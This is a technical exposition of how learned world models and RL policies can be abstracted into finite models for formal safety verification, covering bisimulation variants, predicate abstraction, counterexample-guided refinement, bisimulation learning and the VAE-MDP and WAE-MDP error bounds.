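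Staying in one class forever is called *divergence*, and a definition that ignores it merges too much. In the variant, s1, s2, s3 and s4 are all safe and can all reach s5 through safe states. Stutter equivalence that ignores divergence puts them in one class, even though every run from s4 reaches s5 and a run from s3 can circle the loop forever. If s5 is the only "goal" state and the quotient omits the class's transition to itself, the checker gives a false proof of "eventually goal". If the quotient includes that transition, the checker no longer proves the property, which is the wrong answer for s4. Distinguishing states by whether they can diverge gives four classes, {s1, s2, s3}, {s4}, {s5} and {s6}, and the right answer for each. *Divergence-Preserving Branching Bisimilarity* (2020) cites a result by De Nicola and Vaandrager that, for finite systems, a relation that accounts for divergence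 in this way matches CTL\* without *next* exactly.

Deterministic systems need no separate check, because a stutter bisimulation of a deterministic system never merges a state that stays in its class forever with one that leaves. *Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer, 2024), which trains a classifier to find such partitions, proves this. Each state has only one run, so a state that stays cannot match the other state's move out of the class. The result applies to a learned world model if the policy is fixed and the model predicts a single next state, but not if the model allows several next states.

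### Probabilistic bisimulation

When the finite model keeps the probabilities of the learned dynamics, matching moves is no longer enough. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, define a *probabilistic bisimulation* as an equivalence in which any two related states s and t have the same label and, for every class C, the same total probability of moving into C:

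L(s) = L(t) and P(s, C) = P(t, C).

The probabilities of reaching individual members of C can differ. The quotient preserves the logic PCTL\*, which can express requirements such as "the probability of ever becoming unsafe is below 1%".

A learned model only estimates probabilities, so testing them for exact equality is unreliable. An arbitrarily small error can separate states that belong together, which enlarges the quotient and wastes effort but is harmless. Merging states that should stay separate is more serious. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) compares a coin that always lands on heads with one that lands on tails with probability ε per toss. At ε = 0 the two are bisimilar. For any positive ε, the second coin eventually lands on tails with probability 1, while the first never does. If "tails" means "unsafe" and the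 training data contain no example of the rare event, the estimate of ε may well be zero, and the builder then merges a safe state with one that is certain to fail eventually.

Fatmi and colleagues propose a stricter relation, *robust bisimilarity*. It requires that two states can run side by side, with their random choices coordinated, so that both runs end up in the same concrete state with probability 1. For such pairs, small errors in the probabilities cause only small differences in behaviour. A polynomial-time algorithm computes the relation, so a builder can find the pairs that are risky to merge.

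Another approach tolerates differences in the probabilities from the outset. In an *ε-bisimulation*, related states must still have exactly the same label, but the probabilities of matching moves can differ by up to ε. For any requirement that depends only on the first k steps, Spork and colleagues give a bound on how far the probabilities of satisfying it can differ between two related states:

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

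With ε = 0.01, this bound is about 10% after 10 steps and 63% after 100. Over unlimited time, there is no useful bound. For example, the two coins are ε-bisimilar, but their probabilities of ever landing on tails are 0 and 1.

The builder can solve this problem by giving a separate label to exactly those states that can never reach the unsafe set. The first coin then has this label and the second does not, so they can no longer be related. For states that remain related, the probabilities of ever becoming unsafe differ by at most ε times the expected number of steps until the run reaches an unsafe state or one with the new label. If ε is 0.001 and this takes 50 steps on average, the difference is at most 5 percentage points.

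### Infinite systems and approximate bisimulation

On a latent space of real-valued vectors, partition refinement may never finish. For example, suppose a latent coordinate x between 0 and 1 doubles at every step until it reaches 1, where it stays, and only x = 1 is unsafe. States from ½ up to 1 become unsafe after one step, states from ¼ up to ½ after two, and so on. Each round of refinement separates one more interval from the rest, so the coarsest bisimulation has infinitely many classes, even though the space is bounded and the dynamics are simple.

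Ignoring step counts helps here. The stutter quotient has only three abstract states: x = 1, everything strictly between 0 and 1, and x = 0, which never moves. In Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer's main example, a program repeatedly subtracts the smaller of two integers from the larger until they are equal. The number of subtractions has no upper limit, but three classes are again enough: equal pairs; unequal pairs of positive integers, which eventually become equal; and all other pairs, which never do.

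Some systems have no finite quotient of either type. Let x double at every step and drop its whole-number part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4, and let the label "high" mean that x is at least ½. The labels along a run give the binary digits of x, so every point needs its own class. The quotient is still infinite under stutter bisimulation, because the number of switches between "high" and "not high" matters. A run from ½ switches once before it settles at zero, a run from ⅝ switches three times, and a run from 21/32 switches five times. In both doubling examples, the dynamics move neighbouring states apart, so small differences in position eventually become differences in label.

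Some infinite systems have exact finite quotients. Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*, trace the search for them to Alur and Dill's work on timed automata. The paper relaxes the condition on labels to cover a wider class of systems. Each state has an output, which in the paper's construction is the state's position. An *ε-approximate bisimulation* requires related states to have outputs at most ε apart, rather than equal, but their moves must still match. The paper proves that such a model exists for any ε > 0 if any two trajectories under the same inputs converge over time. If the state space is also bounded, the model is finite.

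Closeness of outputs does not imply equality of labels. Two states can be less than ε apart and on opposite sides of the boundary of the unsafe region. The builder can compensate with a margin:

- If every abstract run stays more than ε away from the unsafe region, no concrete run enters it.
- If some abstract run reaches a point that lies inside the unsafe region together with everything within ε of it, a concrete run really does become unsafe.
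- If neither is the case, the model is too coarse to decide.

An ε-bisimulation of a probabilistic system needs no such margin because it relaxes only the probabilities, but an ε-approximate bisimulation needs one wherever the requirement refers to a region. In a learned latent space, the margin is a distance in that space, so it is useful only if the encoder places safe and unsafe situations far enough apart.

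The convergence condition is also hard to meet. In CartPole, two poles that start at slightly different angles move further apart under the same pushes, so a faithful model would not satisfy it. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a system that doubles x at every step, where x ranges from 1 upwards without limit. Suppose two different points share an abstract state. Both must stay within ε of the same abstract run, so they can never be more than 2ε apart. But the distance between them doubles at every step, so it eventually exceeds 2ε for any fixed ε, however large.

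Their alternative is an error bound that varies with location. On this unbounded range, a bound of one third of the abstract state's value works, though it still takes infinitely many abstract states. On the bounded range from 1 to 16, a uniform bound of 0.5 needs 32 abstract states, while a bound that grows from 0.5 at x = 1 to 3 at x = 13 needs eight. For safety labels, the natural choice is a tight bound near the edge of the unsafe region and a loose one elsewhere, since an error in position far from the edge cannot change the label.

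## How can predicates be used to draw the partition?

A builder can rule out mixed states from the start by grouping only concrete states that have the same labels. *Predicate abstraction* can do this with a list of predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on a concrete state, such as "x is at least 5". Two concrete states share an abstract state exactly when they give the same result on every test, so each abstract state corresponds to a row of truth values, one per predicate. If the list includes every atomic proposition in the requirement, the concrete states in each abstract state agree on all of those propositions, and the partition is "appropriate" in the sense of Clarke and colleagues.

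### Computing the transitions

Predicate abstraction goes back to Graf and Saidi's *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS* (1997), which applies it to programs with infinitely many states. The algorithm explores abstract states, starting from the initial one. For each program step from an abstract state, a theorem prover tries to prove that each predicate is always true after the step, and also tries to prove that it is always false. If one proof succeeds, the predicate has that truth value in the successor. If both fail, the tool keeps successors with either value. A weak prover can therefore add transitions to the finite model but never remove one, so the model still has every behaviour of the program.

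A program with p possible steps and k predicates needs up to 2pk + 1 proofs for each abstract state. With four steps and ten predicates, that is 81 proofs per state, or about 83,000 in total if all 1,024 abstract states are reachable. Graf and Saidi put the practical limit at a few thousand successor computations. The actual number of proofs is usually much lower, because many steps leave a predicate unchanged and many abstract states are unreachable.

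The example of the alternating bit protocol, which sends messages over an unreliable channel, shows that label predicates may not be enough for a proof. The protocol must ensure that the list of received messages either equals the list of sent messages or lacks only the latest one. Using predicates taken from the conditions that trigger the protocol's steps, the tool built a graph of five abstract states in 68 seconds. Adding the two halves of the requirement as predicates made the labels agree but did not prove the requirement. The proof succeeded once the tool also had a predicate about the channel's contents, that the message in transit is the last one sent.

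### How many abstract states there are

A list of k predicates gives at most 2ᵏ abstract states, and fewer if some combinations of truth values are contradictory. Clarke and colleagues give an example with two variables x and y, each 0, 1 or 2, and the predicates x = y, x < y and y = 2. Of the eight possible combinations, two are removed because x = y and x < y cannot both be true. One more is removed because x cannot be greater than y when y = 2, which leaves five abstract states.

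Geometry can rule out far more combinations of predicate values. Suppose each predicate is true on one side of a straight line in the plane and false on the other. The nth line crosses each earlier line at most once, so the earlier lines cut it into at most n pieces. Each piece divides one existing region in two, so the nth line adds at most n regions. Ten lines therefore give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 regions, far fewer than the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of true and false.

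This saving disappears in high dimensions. In a space of d dimensions, k flat cuts give at most C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, d) regions, where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i cuts out of k. If d is at least k, the sum is 2ᵏ. Twenty cuts through a 26-dimensional latent space can therefore produce all 1,048,576 combinations. That is still far fewer than the 10²⁶ cells of a grid with ten intervals per coordinate, because the count depends on how many cuts the builder chooses and stops growing with the dimension once d reaches k.

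### Partitions of continuous spaces in control

Engineers who derive controllers from temporal-logic requirements face the same task in spaces of positions and speeds. *An Iterative Abstraction Algorithm for Reactive Correct-by-Construction Controller Synthesis* starts from a label-respecting partition, which it calls *proposition-preserving*.

The algorithm then connects cell X to cell Y if every state in X has some control action that takes it into Y in one time step. This test has to be stricter than existential abstraction because the controller must be able to make the move from any state in X.

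When the propositions are linear inequalities, the cells can be convex polytopes (regions with flat sides and no dents). *Automatic Trajectory Synthesis for Real-Time Temporal Logic* (2020) constructs polytopes so that the same propositions hold at every point within each one, and turns each polytope into one abstract state. The resulting finite model simulates the continuous system.

Curved boundaries are harder to handle. Liu points out that a grid may not preserve a proposition of the form g(x) ≤ 0, where g is a polynomial, and strengthens the labels to compensate. A builder can also add g(x) ≤ 0 to the list of predicates. In the unicycle example, six of the 100 position cells overlap the forbidden disc. The predicate "less than 5 units from the obstacle" would split each of the six into a forbidden part and an allowed part, giving 106 cells, none of them mixed. However, twelve cells would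 then have a curved side, which makes it harder to compute where the dynamics send them.

### Predicates on a latent vector

The dynamics of a learned world model act on the latent vector z, so each predicate has to be a function of z. "The robot is less than 5 units from the obstacle" does not qualify until somebody supplies a rule for reading it off the vector. The simplest rule is a linear classifier,

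w · z + b ≥ 0,

where the weights w and the offset b come from training on latent states with known labels. It cuts the latent space into two halves along a flat boundary. The formula also works for a discrete code. If 1,024 zeros and ones represent DreamerV2's 32 categorical variables, with a single one for each variable, then w · z adds up 32 weights, one for the current value of each variable.

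A classifier with several layers can replace w · z + b. The partition still preserves the classifier's label exactly, however complicated the boundary, because the classifier's output determines which cell each latent state belongs to.

For a learned world model, Graf and Saidi's proofs must now be about the dynamics network f. If the model predicts a single next state, the builder has to find out whether w · f(z) + b is at least 0 for every z in a cell, or below 0 for every z in it. Neural-network verification tools compute guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a region. If the bounds on w · f(z) + b lie on both sides of zero, the finite model keeps both successors.

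### Refining the partition with counterexamples

The requirement supplies the label predicates but not the other distinctions a proof may need, such as the one about the message in transit. Clarke and colleagues find these distinctions automatically, with a method called *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*:

1. Start from a label-respecting partition and build the finite model.
2. Run the model checker. If the requirement holds, stop, because it also holds in the concrete system.
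3. Otherwise, replay the counterexample in the concrete system. If some concrete run follows it, report a real violation.
4. If none does, split the abstract state where the replay got stuck, and return to step 2.

The replay tracks a set of concrete states, starting with the initial states in the first abstract state of the counterexample. At each step, it computes all successors of the current set and keeps those that lie in the next abstract state. The counterexample is spurious if the set becomes empty.

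The basic six-state system illustrates the loop. The label partition has two abstract states, {s1, s2, s3, s4, s6} and {s5}, and the checker reports that a run can go straight from the large one to the unsafe one. The replay starts with {s1}, whose only successor is s2. Since s2 is not in {s5}, the set is empty and the counterexample is spurious. The members of the large abstract state now fall into three groups:

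- *Dead-end* states, which the replay reached but which cannot make the next move: s1.
- *Bad* states, which can make the next move but which the replay did not reach: s4.
- *Irrelevant* states, which are neither: s2, s3 and s6.

The split has to separate s1 from s4, and the irrelevant states can go with either. If they stay with s1, the new partition is {s1, s2, s3, s6}, {s4} and {s5}, and the checker proves the requirement without another split. If they go with s4, the next counterexample passes through {s1} and {s2, s3, s4, s6}. Always grouping the irrelevant states with the bad states takes three splits in total and produces five abstract states. Clarke and colleagues' tool uses this rule as a heuristic, though they mention the alternatives.

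Splitting an abstract state cannot create a mixed state, because if all its members have the same label, so do the members of every subset. The builder therefore only has to make sure the labels agree once, in the initial partition. For a finite system, the loop must also end, because each split produces smaller abstract states and none can have fewer than one member.

Requirements such as "eventually goal" need an extra step, because their counterexamples are infinite runs that enter a loop. One pass around the abstract loop isn't enough to confirm such a counterexample, so Clarke and colleagues replay the loop m + 1 times, where m is the number of members in the smallest abstract state on the loop. A concrete run that completes all these passes must visit some member of that state twice, so it can repeat the stretch between the two visits forever.

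### The cost of a good split

In the six-state system, any set of states can form an abstract state, so a minimal split always has two parts. Large hardware designs can't be partitioned this freely. Clarke and colleagues divide the variables into clusters and partition each cluster's values separately, so every abstract state is a rectangular block. Splitting one cluster's values therefore cuts across the whole block. In one of their examples, the block pairs the values 3, 4 and 5 of one variable with 7, 8 and 9 of another. One valid refinement splits this block into six parts, and a better one splits it into four.

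They prove that finding the refinement with the fewest parts is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. The proof depends on the irrelevant states. Without them there is a unique coarsest refinement, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds it. The tool therefore treats irrelevant states as if they were bad. The result may have more parts than necessary, but it always removes the counterexample. A latent space that a builder cuts coordinate by coordinate has the same block structure, so it has the same problem.

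The heuristic worked on a Fujitsu multimedia processor. Engineers had already removed several units and the data path by hand, which left about 500 latches (one-bit memory elements). Two leading model checkers of the time, NuSMV and a version of SMV by Yang and others, could not handle this design. The new tool abstracted 144 of the design's variables and, after three refinement steps, found a previously unnoticed bug. On a smaller industrial design with 190 one-bit variables, it cut the checking time from 617 seconds to 15.

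Refinement may never end in an infinite system. Ball, Podelski and Rajamani (2002), in *Relative Completeness of Abstraction Refinement for Software Model Checking*, note that checking even simple safety requirements of programs is undecidable, so no procedure can always find a sufficient set of predicates. They prove a weaker guarantee for a procedure that starts with the predicates that define the unsafe states. In each round, it adds the predicates that describe which states can reach the current set in one step. Another method also works backwards from the unsafe states, but speeds up the search by dropping conditions, for example by replacing "x is between 0 and n" with "x is at least 0". The refinement procedure succeeds whenever this method does, even if an oracle chooses which conditions to drop and when.

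The new predicates are easy to write down when the latent model f predicts a single next state. If "unsafe" means w · z + b ≥ 0, then a state becomes unsafe in one step exactly when w · f(z) + b ≥ 0, and in two steps when w · f(f(z)) + b ≥ 0. Each additional step adds another copy of the network to the predicate, which makes the proofs harder.

### Learning a bisimulation

Counterexample-guided refinement tailors the finite model to a single requirement. *Bisimulation Learning*, by Abate and colleagues, instead looks for a stutter bisimulation, whose quotient gives the right answer for every requirement on runs that uses the same propositions and omits the *next* operator. The method trains a classifier on sample states and then proves that the result holds for all states, whereas partition refinement computes the successors of whole regions.

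The classifier is a decision tree. Its top nodes test the label predicates and stay fixed during training. The nodes below test linear inequalities with adjustable coefficients, and each leaf assigns a class, which becomes an abstract state. Every setting of the coefficients therefore gives a partition that respects the labels, so the coefficients can be trained solely to capture behaviour.

Three functions describe a candidate solution. The classifier f gives the class of each state, g gives the next class after each class, and a *ranking function* h for each class c assigns whole numbers from zero upwards to its states. If T(s) is the successor of s, every state s in class c has to meet two conditions:

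- If g(c) is another class d, then either T(s) is in d, or T(s) is still in c and h(T(s)) < h(s).
- If T(s) is in another class d, then g(c) = d.

A whole number cannot keep falling without going below zero. The first condition therefore forces every run in c to move to d eventually, although some runs may take much longer than others. The second condition prevents runs from leaving for any other class. If g(c) = c, it prevents them from leaving at all.

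The program that repeatedly subtracts the smaller of two integers from the larger illustrates how the parts work together. The top nodes test x ≤ y and y ≤ x. If both are true, the numbers are equal and the program has stopped. The lower nodes have to separate the unequal pairs in which both integers are positive from the other unequal pairs. For the positive pairs, x + y is a suitable ranking function, because each subtraction lowers the sum by at least 1. For the others, g(c) = c, because subtracting zero or a negative number from the larger integer never makes the two equal.

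An SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas with arithmetic have a solution, does both the learning and the checking. As the learner, it looks for coefficients that satisfy the two conditions on a finite set of sample states. As the verifier, it searches the entire state space for a state that violates them. If it finds one, that state is added to the samples, and the learner searches again. If the learner finds no solution, the tree gets another layer, which doubles the number of available classes. When the verifier proves that no violation exists, the partition is a stutter bisimulation, even if the state space is infinite.

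Abate and colleagues tested the method on protocols that keep the clocks of several machines in step. They compared it with two algorithms in the model checker nuXmv: one that stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), and one called IC3, which relies on a logic solver. The requirements were that the clocks always stay close together ("safe") and that they agree again and again ("sync"). Finer time steps make the state space larger. For the correct version of one protocol, TTEthernet, the times in seconds were:

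| States | Bisimulation Learning, both requirements | BDDs, safe | BDDs, sync | IC3, safe | IC3, sync |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 2.5 × 10⁶ | 1.2 | 1.8 | 31 | over 500 | over 500 |
| 2.5 × 10⁸ | 1.6 | 193 | over 500 | over 500 | over 500 |

The learning time hardly grows because the quotient stays small while the number of concrete states increases a millionfold. These protocols suit the method because they run for long stretches without a label change. On the smallest version, the BDD algorithm was faster.

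If a system has no finite stutter bisimulation, the learner enlarges its tree forever. One such system is a counter that falls by one at each step until it reaches zero, with the labels "zero", "even" and "odd".

### Systems with several possible moves

*Bisimulation Learning* requires that each state have exactly one successor. *Branching Bisimulation Learning*, by Abate and colleagues, allows up to k successors for some fixed k. It keeps the fixed top nodes but uses a ranking function r on pairs of states. Suppose s and t are in the same class and s can move to s′. Then at least one of these must be true:

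- t can move to a state in the class of s′.
- s′ is in the same class as s, and r(s′, s′) < r(s, s).
- t can move to some t′ in its own class, with r(s′, t′) < r(s′, t).

The last two options allow one of the states to stay in its class for only finitely many steps, since r cannot decrease forever. Because k is fixed, the solver can check the successors one by one, so the conditions need no quantifiers over successors. Like any stutter quotient, the result preserves CTL\* without *next*.

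In the paper's example, a program on two integers runs while x is positive and sometimes has a free choice between two subtractions. The method finds that the line 2x = y divides the running states into two classes. One class contains exactly the states from which the program may either stop or run forever, depending on its choices.

In a rerun of the largest TTEthernet test, the new method took 0.7 seconds and the older one 1.8, while the BDD algorithm took 57 seconds for "safe" and timed out on "sync". On a looping program with 2¹⁷ states, nuXmv exceeded its 500-second limit, while the learned quotient took 0.42 seconds and covered the version with unlimited integers. But nuXmv was much faster on three programs in which two robots must avoid a collision, taking 0.02 to 0.03 seconds while the new method took 0.5 to 1.0. The new method also timed out on one program in the tests of requirements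 on runs and on another in the branching-time tests.

### What stands in the way with neural dynamics

The experiments in these papers do not include a learned world model. Graf and Saidi verified communication protocols, Clarke and colleagues verified hardware designs, and the experiments in the two bisimulation papers used programs and protocols with integer variables. Reed and colleagues built a finite model on a learned latent space, but without exact label predicates.

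The main obstacle for bisimulation learning is the verifier, which has to reason about the transition function T over the entire state space. In the simpler benchmarks T is a few lines of integer arithmetic, but in a world model it is a neural network. A network with ReLU units, each of which outputs either its input or zero, is piecewise linear, and the solver may have to consider up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units for n units. Smooth activation functions such as tanh fall outside linear arithmetic. Abate and colleagues choose linear tests and ranking functions to stay within linear arithmetic, and warn that non-linear ones lead to problems that take a lot of computation to solve and are sometimes undecidable.

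The argument about ranking functions also fails for real-valued latent vectors, because a whole number can fall only finitely many times before it reaches zero, while a real number can keep halving forever. The builder would have to require each step to lower the rank by at least some fixed amount. *Bisimulation Learning* names continuous states and neural classifiers as future extensions, and describes continuous states as harder because they leave less freedom in how to represent numbers.

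The branching version requires a finite limit, k, on the number of possible next states, so whether it applies depends on where the model's uncertainty comes from. If the model predicts a single next state for each of five actions, k = 5. A Gaussian prediction doesn't qualify because it allows infinitely many next states. A code with 32³² possible values gives a finite k, but no solver can go through that many next states one by one.

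Counterexample-guided refinement needs the exact set of successors at each step of the replay, but for a network the builder usually has only a larger set that contains it. If this larger set becomes empty, the counterexample is spurious. Otherwise, it may still be spurious, so the builder has to find an actual latent run that follows it before reporting a violation. The rule for loops fails because even the smallest abstract state may have infinitely many members.

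Predicate abstraction with a fixed list of predicates is the easiest of these methods to transfer. It needs only one-step bounds on the dynamics network over each cell, and a failed proof at worst adds an extra transition. But with too many extra transitions, the checker produces only spurious counterexamples. The method's usefulness therefore depends on whether a short list of predicates can separate both the labels and the behaviour that leads to them. That depends largely on how the encoder has arranged the latent space.

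## How can a neural encoder carry labels into a discrete latent state?

A builder can train an encoder to output a string of bits directly, rather than divide up a latent space after training. The builder reserves one bit for each atomic proposition, and a program sets that bit to 1 if the proposition is true in the concrete state and 0 otherwise. Training determines only the other bits, so two concrete states with different labels always differ in at least one reserved bit and cannot share a latent state.

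Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez built this device into the VAE-MDP (variational auto-encoded Markov decision process) in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021). They kept it in the model's successor, the WAE-MDP, which trains faster and more reliably (*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, 2023). In both models, the concrete states are states of the environment, such as the position and speed of a cart. The latent states are the abstract states that a checker searches, so the encoder is also the abstraction function.

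### The latent model and its policy

Both methods start with a policy that an agent has learned by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with rewards. The agent can act in the environment, but the methods don't require a description of how the environment works. The theory treats the environment as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), with states, actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward for each state and action, and a labelling function ℓ.

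The *latent MDP* is a much smaller process with finitely many states and actions. It has its own transition probabilities P̄ and labelling function ℓ̄. An embedding φ maps each concrete state to a latent state. If the real actions are continuous, such as engine thrust, another function maps each latent action to a real one.

Training also produces a latent policy, which imitates the original policy but chooses its action from the latent state alone. The checker needs such a policy because the original might brake in one concrete state and accelerate in another that shares its latent state, in which case the latent state would not determine the action. The checker's verdict therefore applies to the latent policy, and it is useful only if that policy can replace the original without performing much worse.

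The guarantees rest on the assumption that the embedding preserves labels:

φ(s) = s̄ implies ℓ(s) = ℓ̄(s̄).

Any two concrete states with the same latent state s̄ have the same label, ℓ̄(s̄), so a learned embedding with this property gives a label-respecting partition. The theory also assumes bounded rewards and an *ergodic* environment, meaning that under any policy the agent visits each part of the state space with a stable long-run frequency, wherever it started. These frequencies form the stationary distribution, ξ. Tasks made up of repeated episodes are ergodic.

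### Reserved label bits

A code of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. If AP is the set of atomic propositions, |AP| of the bits hold the label and the network computes the other n − |AP|. In the WAE-MDP, the network outputs a real number for each learned bit, and the bit is 1 if that number is positive. This hard threshold provides no gradient for training, so a smooth curve replaces it during training. The VAE-MDP encoder assigns each learned bit a probability during training and takes the most likely code afterwards. Neither model needs to do this for the label bits, because a program computes them and the network's weights don't affect them.

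*Bisimulation Learning* used the same idea when it fixed the top nodes of its decision tree to the label tests.

Adding a proposition doubles the number of codes or, if the code length stays the same, halves the number available for each label. In the WAE-MDP's model of Acrobot, a task in which a two-link arm has to swing its tip above a given height, eight of the 13 bits hold labels, which leaves 2⁵ = 32 codes for each label. Six of the eight propositions record the signs of the arm's coordinates and speeds, which the network would probably have had to encode anyway, so the effective loss is less than eight bits.

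### Training the other bits

The VAE-MDP learns from recorded runs of the original policy. Training raises a lower bound on the probability that the latent model assigns to those runs. The bound rises as the model gets better at reconstructing states, actions and rewards and at predicting the next code. This objective measures the error in the latent transitions by Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the guarantees use total variation distance, so training reduces that distance only indirectly. Pinsker's inequality relates the two. For example, an average divergence of 0.02 limits the average total variation distance to 0.1.

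Variational training is also prone to *posterior collapse*, in which the encoder stops using its input and gives nearly every state the same code. When Delgrange and colleagues trained a CartPole model on uniformly sampled data, the latent space shrank to two states. A collapsed encoder still preserves the labels, since the reserved bits don't depend on training. But all states with the same label then share one latent state, as in the two-state partition that gave a spurious counterexample in the six-state example. To prevent collapse, Delgrange and colleagues rewarded the encoder for using many codes and replayed some experiences more often, such as those with rarely used codes.

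The WAE-MDP does not have this problem in the reported experiments. Its objective sums the reconstruction errors, the reward error, the transition error that appears in the guarantees, and a term that penalises differences between the long-run behaviour of the latent policy and that of the original. Two auxiliary networks estimate the last two terms.

In both methods, small imitation errors can lead the latent policy into states that the original policy never visited and that the encoder has not been trained on. For Acrobot and for Pendulum, where a single arm must swing up and balance, the VAE-MDP's training therefore began with a mixture of the two policies that took the latent policy's action half the time.

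### What copying the label leaves open

The builder must be able to compute ℓ for every concrete state, because the encoder needs a state's label whenever it encodes that state, both in training and in use. In a simulator this usually takes one line of code. For CartPole, the 2023 paper labels a state unsafe if the cart's position is 1.5 or more or the pole's angle is 0.15 radians or more. As printed, both tests are one-sided, so a cart far to the left or a pole leaning left counts as safe. The table may just omit an absolute-value sign, but if the code uses the same tests, the reserved bits copy the resulting labels and the verdict covers failures in one direction only.

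With camera images, there is often no such line of code. A trained classifier can fill the reserved bits instead, but the latent state then contains the classifier's mistakes.

Copying also fixes only the label of the present state. When a checker looks ahead, it uses the latent transition model, which has to predict every bit of the next code, including the label bits. Delgrange and colleagues show how this can fail with a system of four latent states and three bits. The first bit means "goal" and the second "unsafe". From the start state, 000, the system moves to

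- 100, a goal state, with probability ½;
- 010, an unsafe state, with probability ¼;
- 011, another unsafe state, with probability ¼.

Suppose the model predicts each bit independently. Its best prediction sets the bits to 1 with probabilities ½, ½ and ¼, which are exactly right for each bit separately but give a badly wrong joint distribution. The model assigns a probability of 3/16 to staying in 000, which the system never does, and ¼ to codes that are both "goal" and "unsafe", which do not exist.

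The VAE-MDP's transition model has this weakness, so the VAE-MDP paper later re-estimated the transition probabilities by counting moves in 200,000 simulated steps. The WAE-MDP predicts the bits one after another, conditioning each on the earlier ones, so it can learn that "goal" rules out "unsafe".

### Measuring the transition error

Errors of this kind count towards the *local transition loss*,

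L_P = average over (s, a) from ξ of D(φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a)).

Here φP is the distribution of the encoded state after a real environment step, and P̄ is the latent model's prediction of that distribution. D is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of latent states. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no latent state in common. For the model with independent bits, D at the start state is 9/16.

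The unsafe latent states form one such set, so the model's probability that the next state is unsafe can be wrong by at most D. A large L_P doesn't imply a large error in this probability, because L_P may come entirely from bits unrelated to safety, and its value alone doesn't show which bits are responsible. Measuring the error of the label bits separately would help with diagnosis, but it could not replace L_P in the guarantee, because an error in another bit now can lead to a wrong label several steps later.

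Since P is unknown, L_P has to be estimated from data. The agent runs the latent policy for T steps, and after each step the program records 1 minus the probability that the latent model gave to the code that actually came next. A lemma in the 2021 paper gives the number of steps after which the average of these values is within ε of its true mean, and a similar estimate for rewards is equally accurate, with probability at least 1 − δ:

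T ≥ ln(4/δ) / (2ε²).

The experiments use ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, which requires 33,424 steps. An accuracy of 0.001 would take about 3.3 million.

This count is optimistic because the proof assumes the steps are independent draws from ξ, but consecutive steps of a real run resemble each other. The average also estimates an upper bound on L_P rather than L_P itself. If a fair coin toss decides between two next codes and the model gives each probability ½, L_P is 0, but the recorded value is ½ at every step. The estimate can therefore be large for a good model of a random process, or for a coarse model whose transitions look random because each latent state covers many concrete ones.

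### From one-step errors to long runs

Under probabilistic bisimulation, two states either match or don't. A *bisimulation distance* grades the mismatch from 0 to 1. For a fixed policy, the label-based version satisfies

d(s, t) = max{ 1 if ℓ(s) ≠ ℓ(t), otherwise 0 ; γ × W(s, t) }.

W(s, t) is the smallest average distance between the successors of s and the successors of t over all ways of pairing them up. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later differences count for less. Two states with different labels are at distance 1, and two states are at distance 0 exactly when they are bisimilar.

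Delgrange and colleagues prove that the average distance between a concrete state and its own latent state is at most

γL_P / (1 − γ).

The same expression bounds the average difference between the environment and the latent MDP in the discounted probability of reaching, for example, an unsafe state. A checker's result for the latent MDP therefore carries over approximately to the environment.

To prove the bound, let A be the average distance between a concrete state and its latent state. The two states have the same label, so the first term of the maximum is 0 and A is γ times the average distance between their successors. That average is at most the sum of two others. The average distance from the real successor to its own latent state is A, since the successor also follows the stationary distribution. The average distance from that latent state to the model's prediction is at most L_P,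 because no distance exceeds 1. Hence A ≤ γ(A + L_P), and solving for A gives the bound.

Label agreement enters in the first step, and the same argument gives the price of breaking it. Suppose the labels of s and φ(s) disagree with stationary probability e, perhaps because a classifier fills the reserved bits. In those states the distance is 1, and adding e to the right-hand side covers them: A ≤ e + γ(A + L_P). The bound becomes

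(e + γL_P) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and L_P = 0.001, perfect labels give a bound of 0.099. If one label in a thousand is also wrong, the bound rises to 0.199. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of roughly 100 steps, over which small transition and label errors add up. Even with a perfect transition model, a classifier with 99% accuracy on the visited states would give a bound of 1, the largest possible distance.

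### Rarely visited states

The bound is an average over the states the latent policy visits, so it gives little information about rare ones. If the agent spends a fraction q of its time in some region, the average distance within that region can be up to 1/q times the overall average. For a region the agent visits once in 10,000 steps, an overall bound of 0.099 becomes 990, which is no restriction. A bound of 0.1 there would require an L_P of about 10⁻⁷, and by the lemma, measuring a loss that precisely would take more than 10¹⁴ steps.

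A good policy seldom comes close to danger, so the model is likely to have little data near unsafe states, and its errors there are likely to have little effect on the average. A safety requirement depends on those errors. The 2021 paper gives a version of the bound for two concrete states that share a latent state, which divides by the stationary probability of each. In a continuous space a single state usually has probability 0, so this version is useful only for regions.

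Label agreement does not have this weakness, because if the builder's program computes ℓ correctly, the reserved bits are right in every state, including those the agent has never visited. The VAE-MDP and WAE-MDP therefore meet the label condition of bisimulation exactly, but meet the condition on moves only on average.

### Results on five control tasks

Both papers test their models on the same five simulated tasks, whose states are two to eight real numbers. Three are CartPole, Acrobot and Pendulum. The other two are MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and LunarLander, in which a small ship has to land. The VAE-MDPs had codes of nine to 16 bits. Their estimated transition losses mostly settled between 0.2 and 0.6, and their latent policies eventually earned about as much reward as the original policies.

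The WAE-MDPs learned up to ten times faster than the VAE-MDPs, with similar or lower losses. For LunarLander, the authors shortened the code from 16 bits to 14 to make verification easier. They then computed a discounted failure value for each latent MDP, with γ = 0.99. One of the label bits in the table marks the end of an episode.

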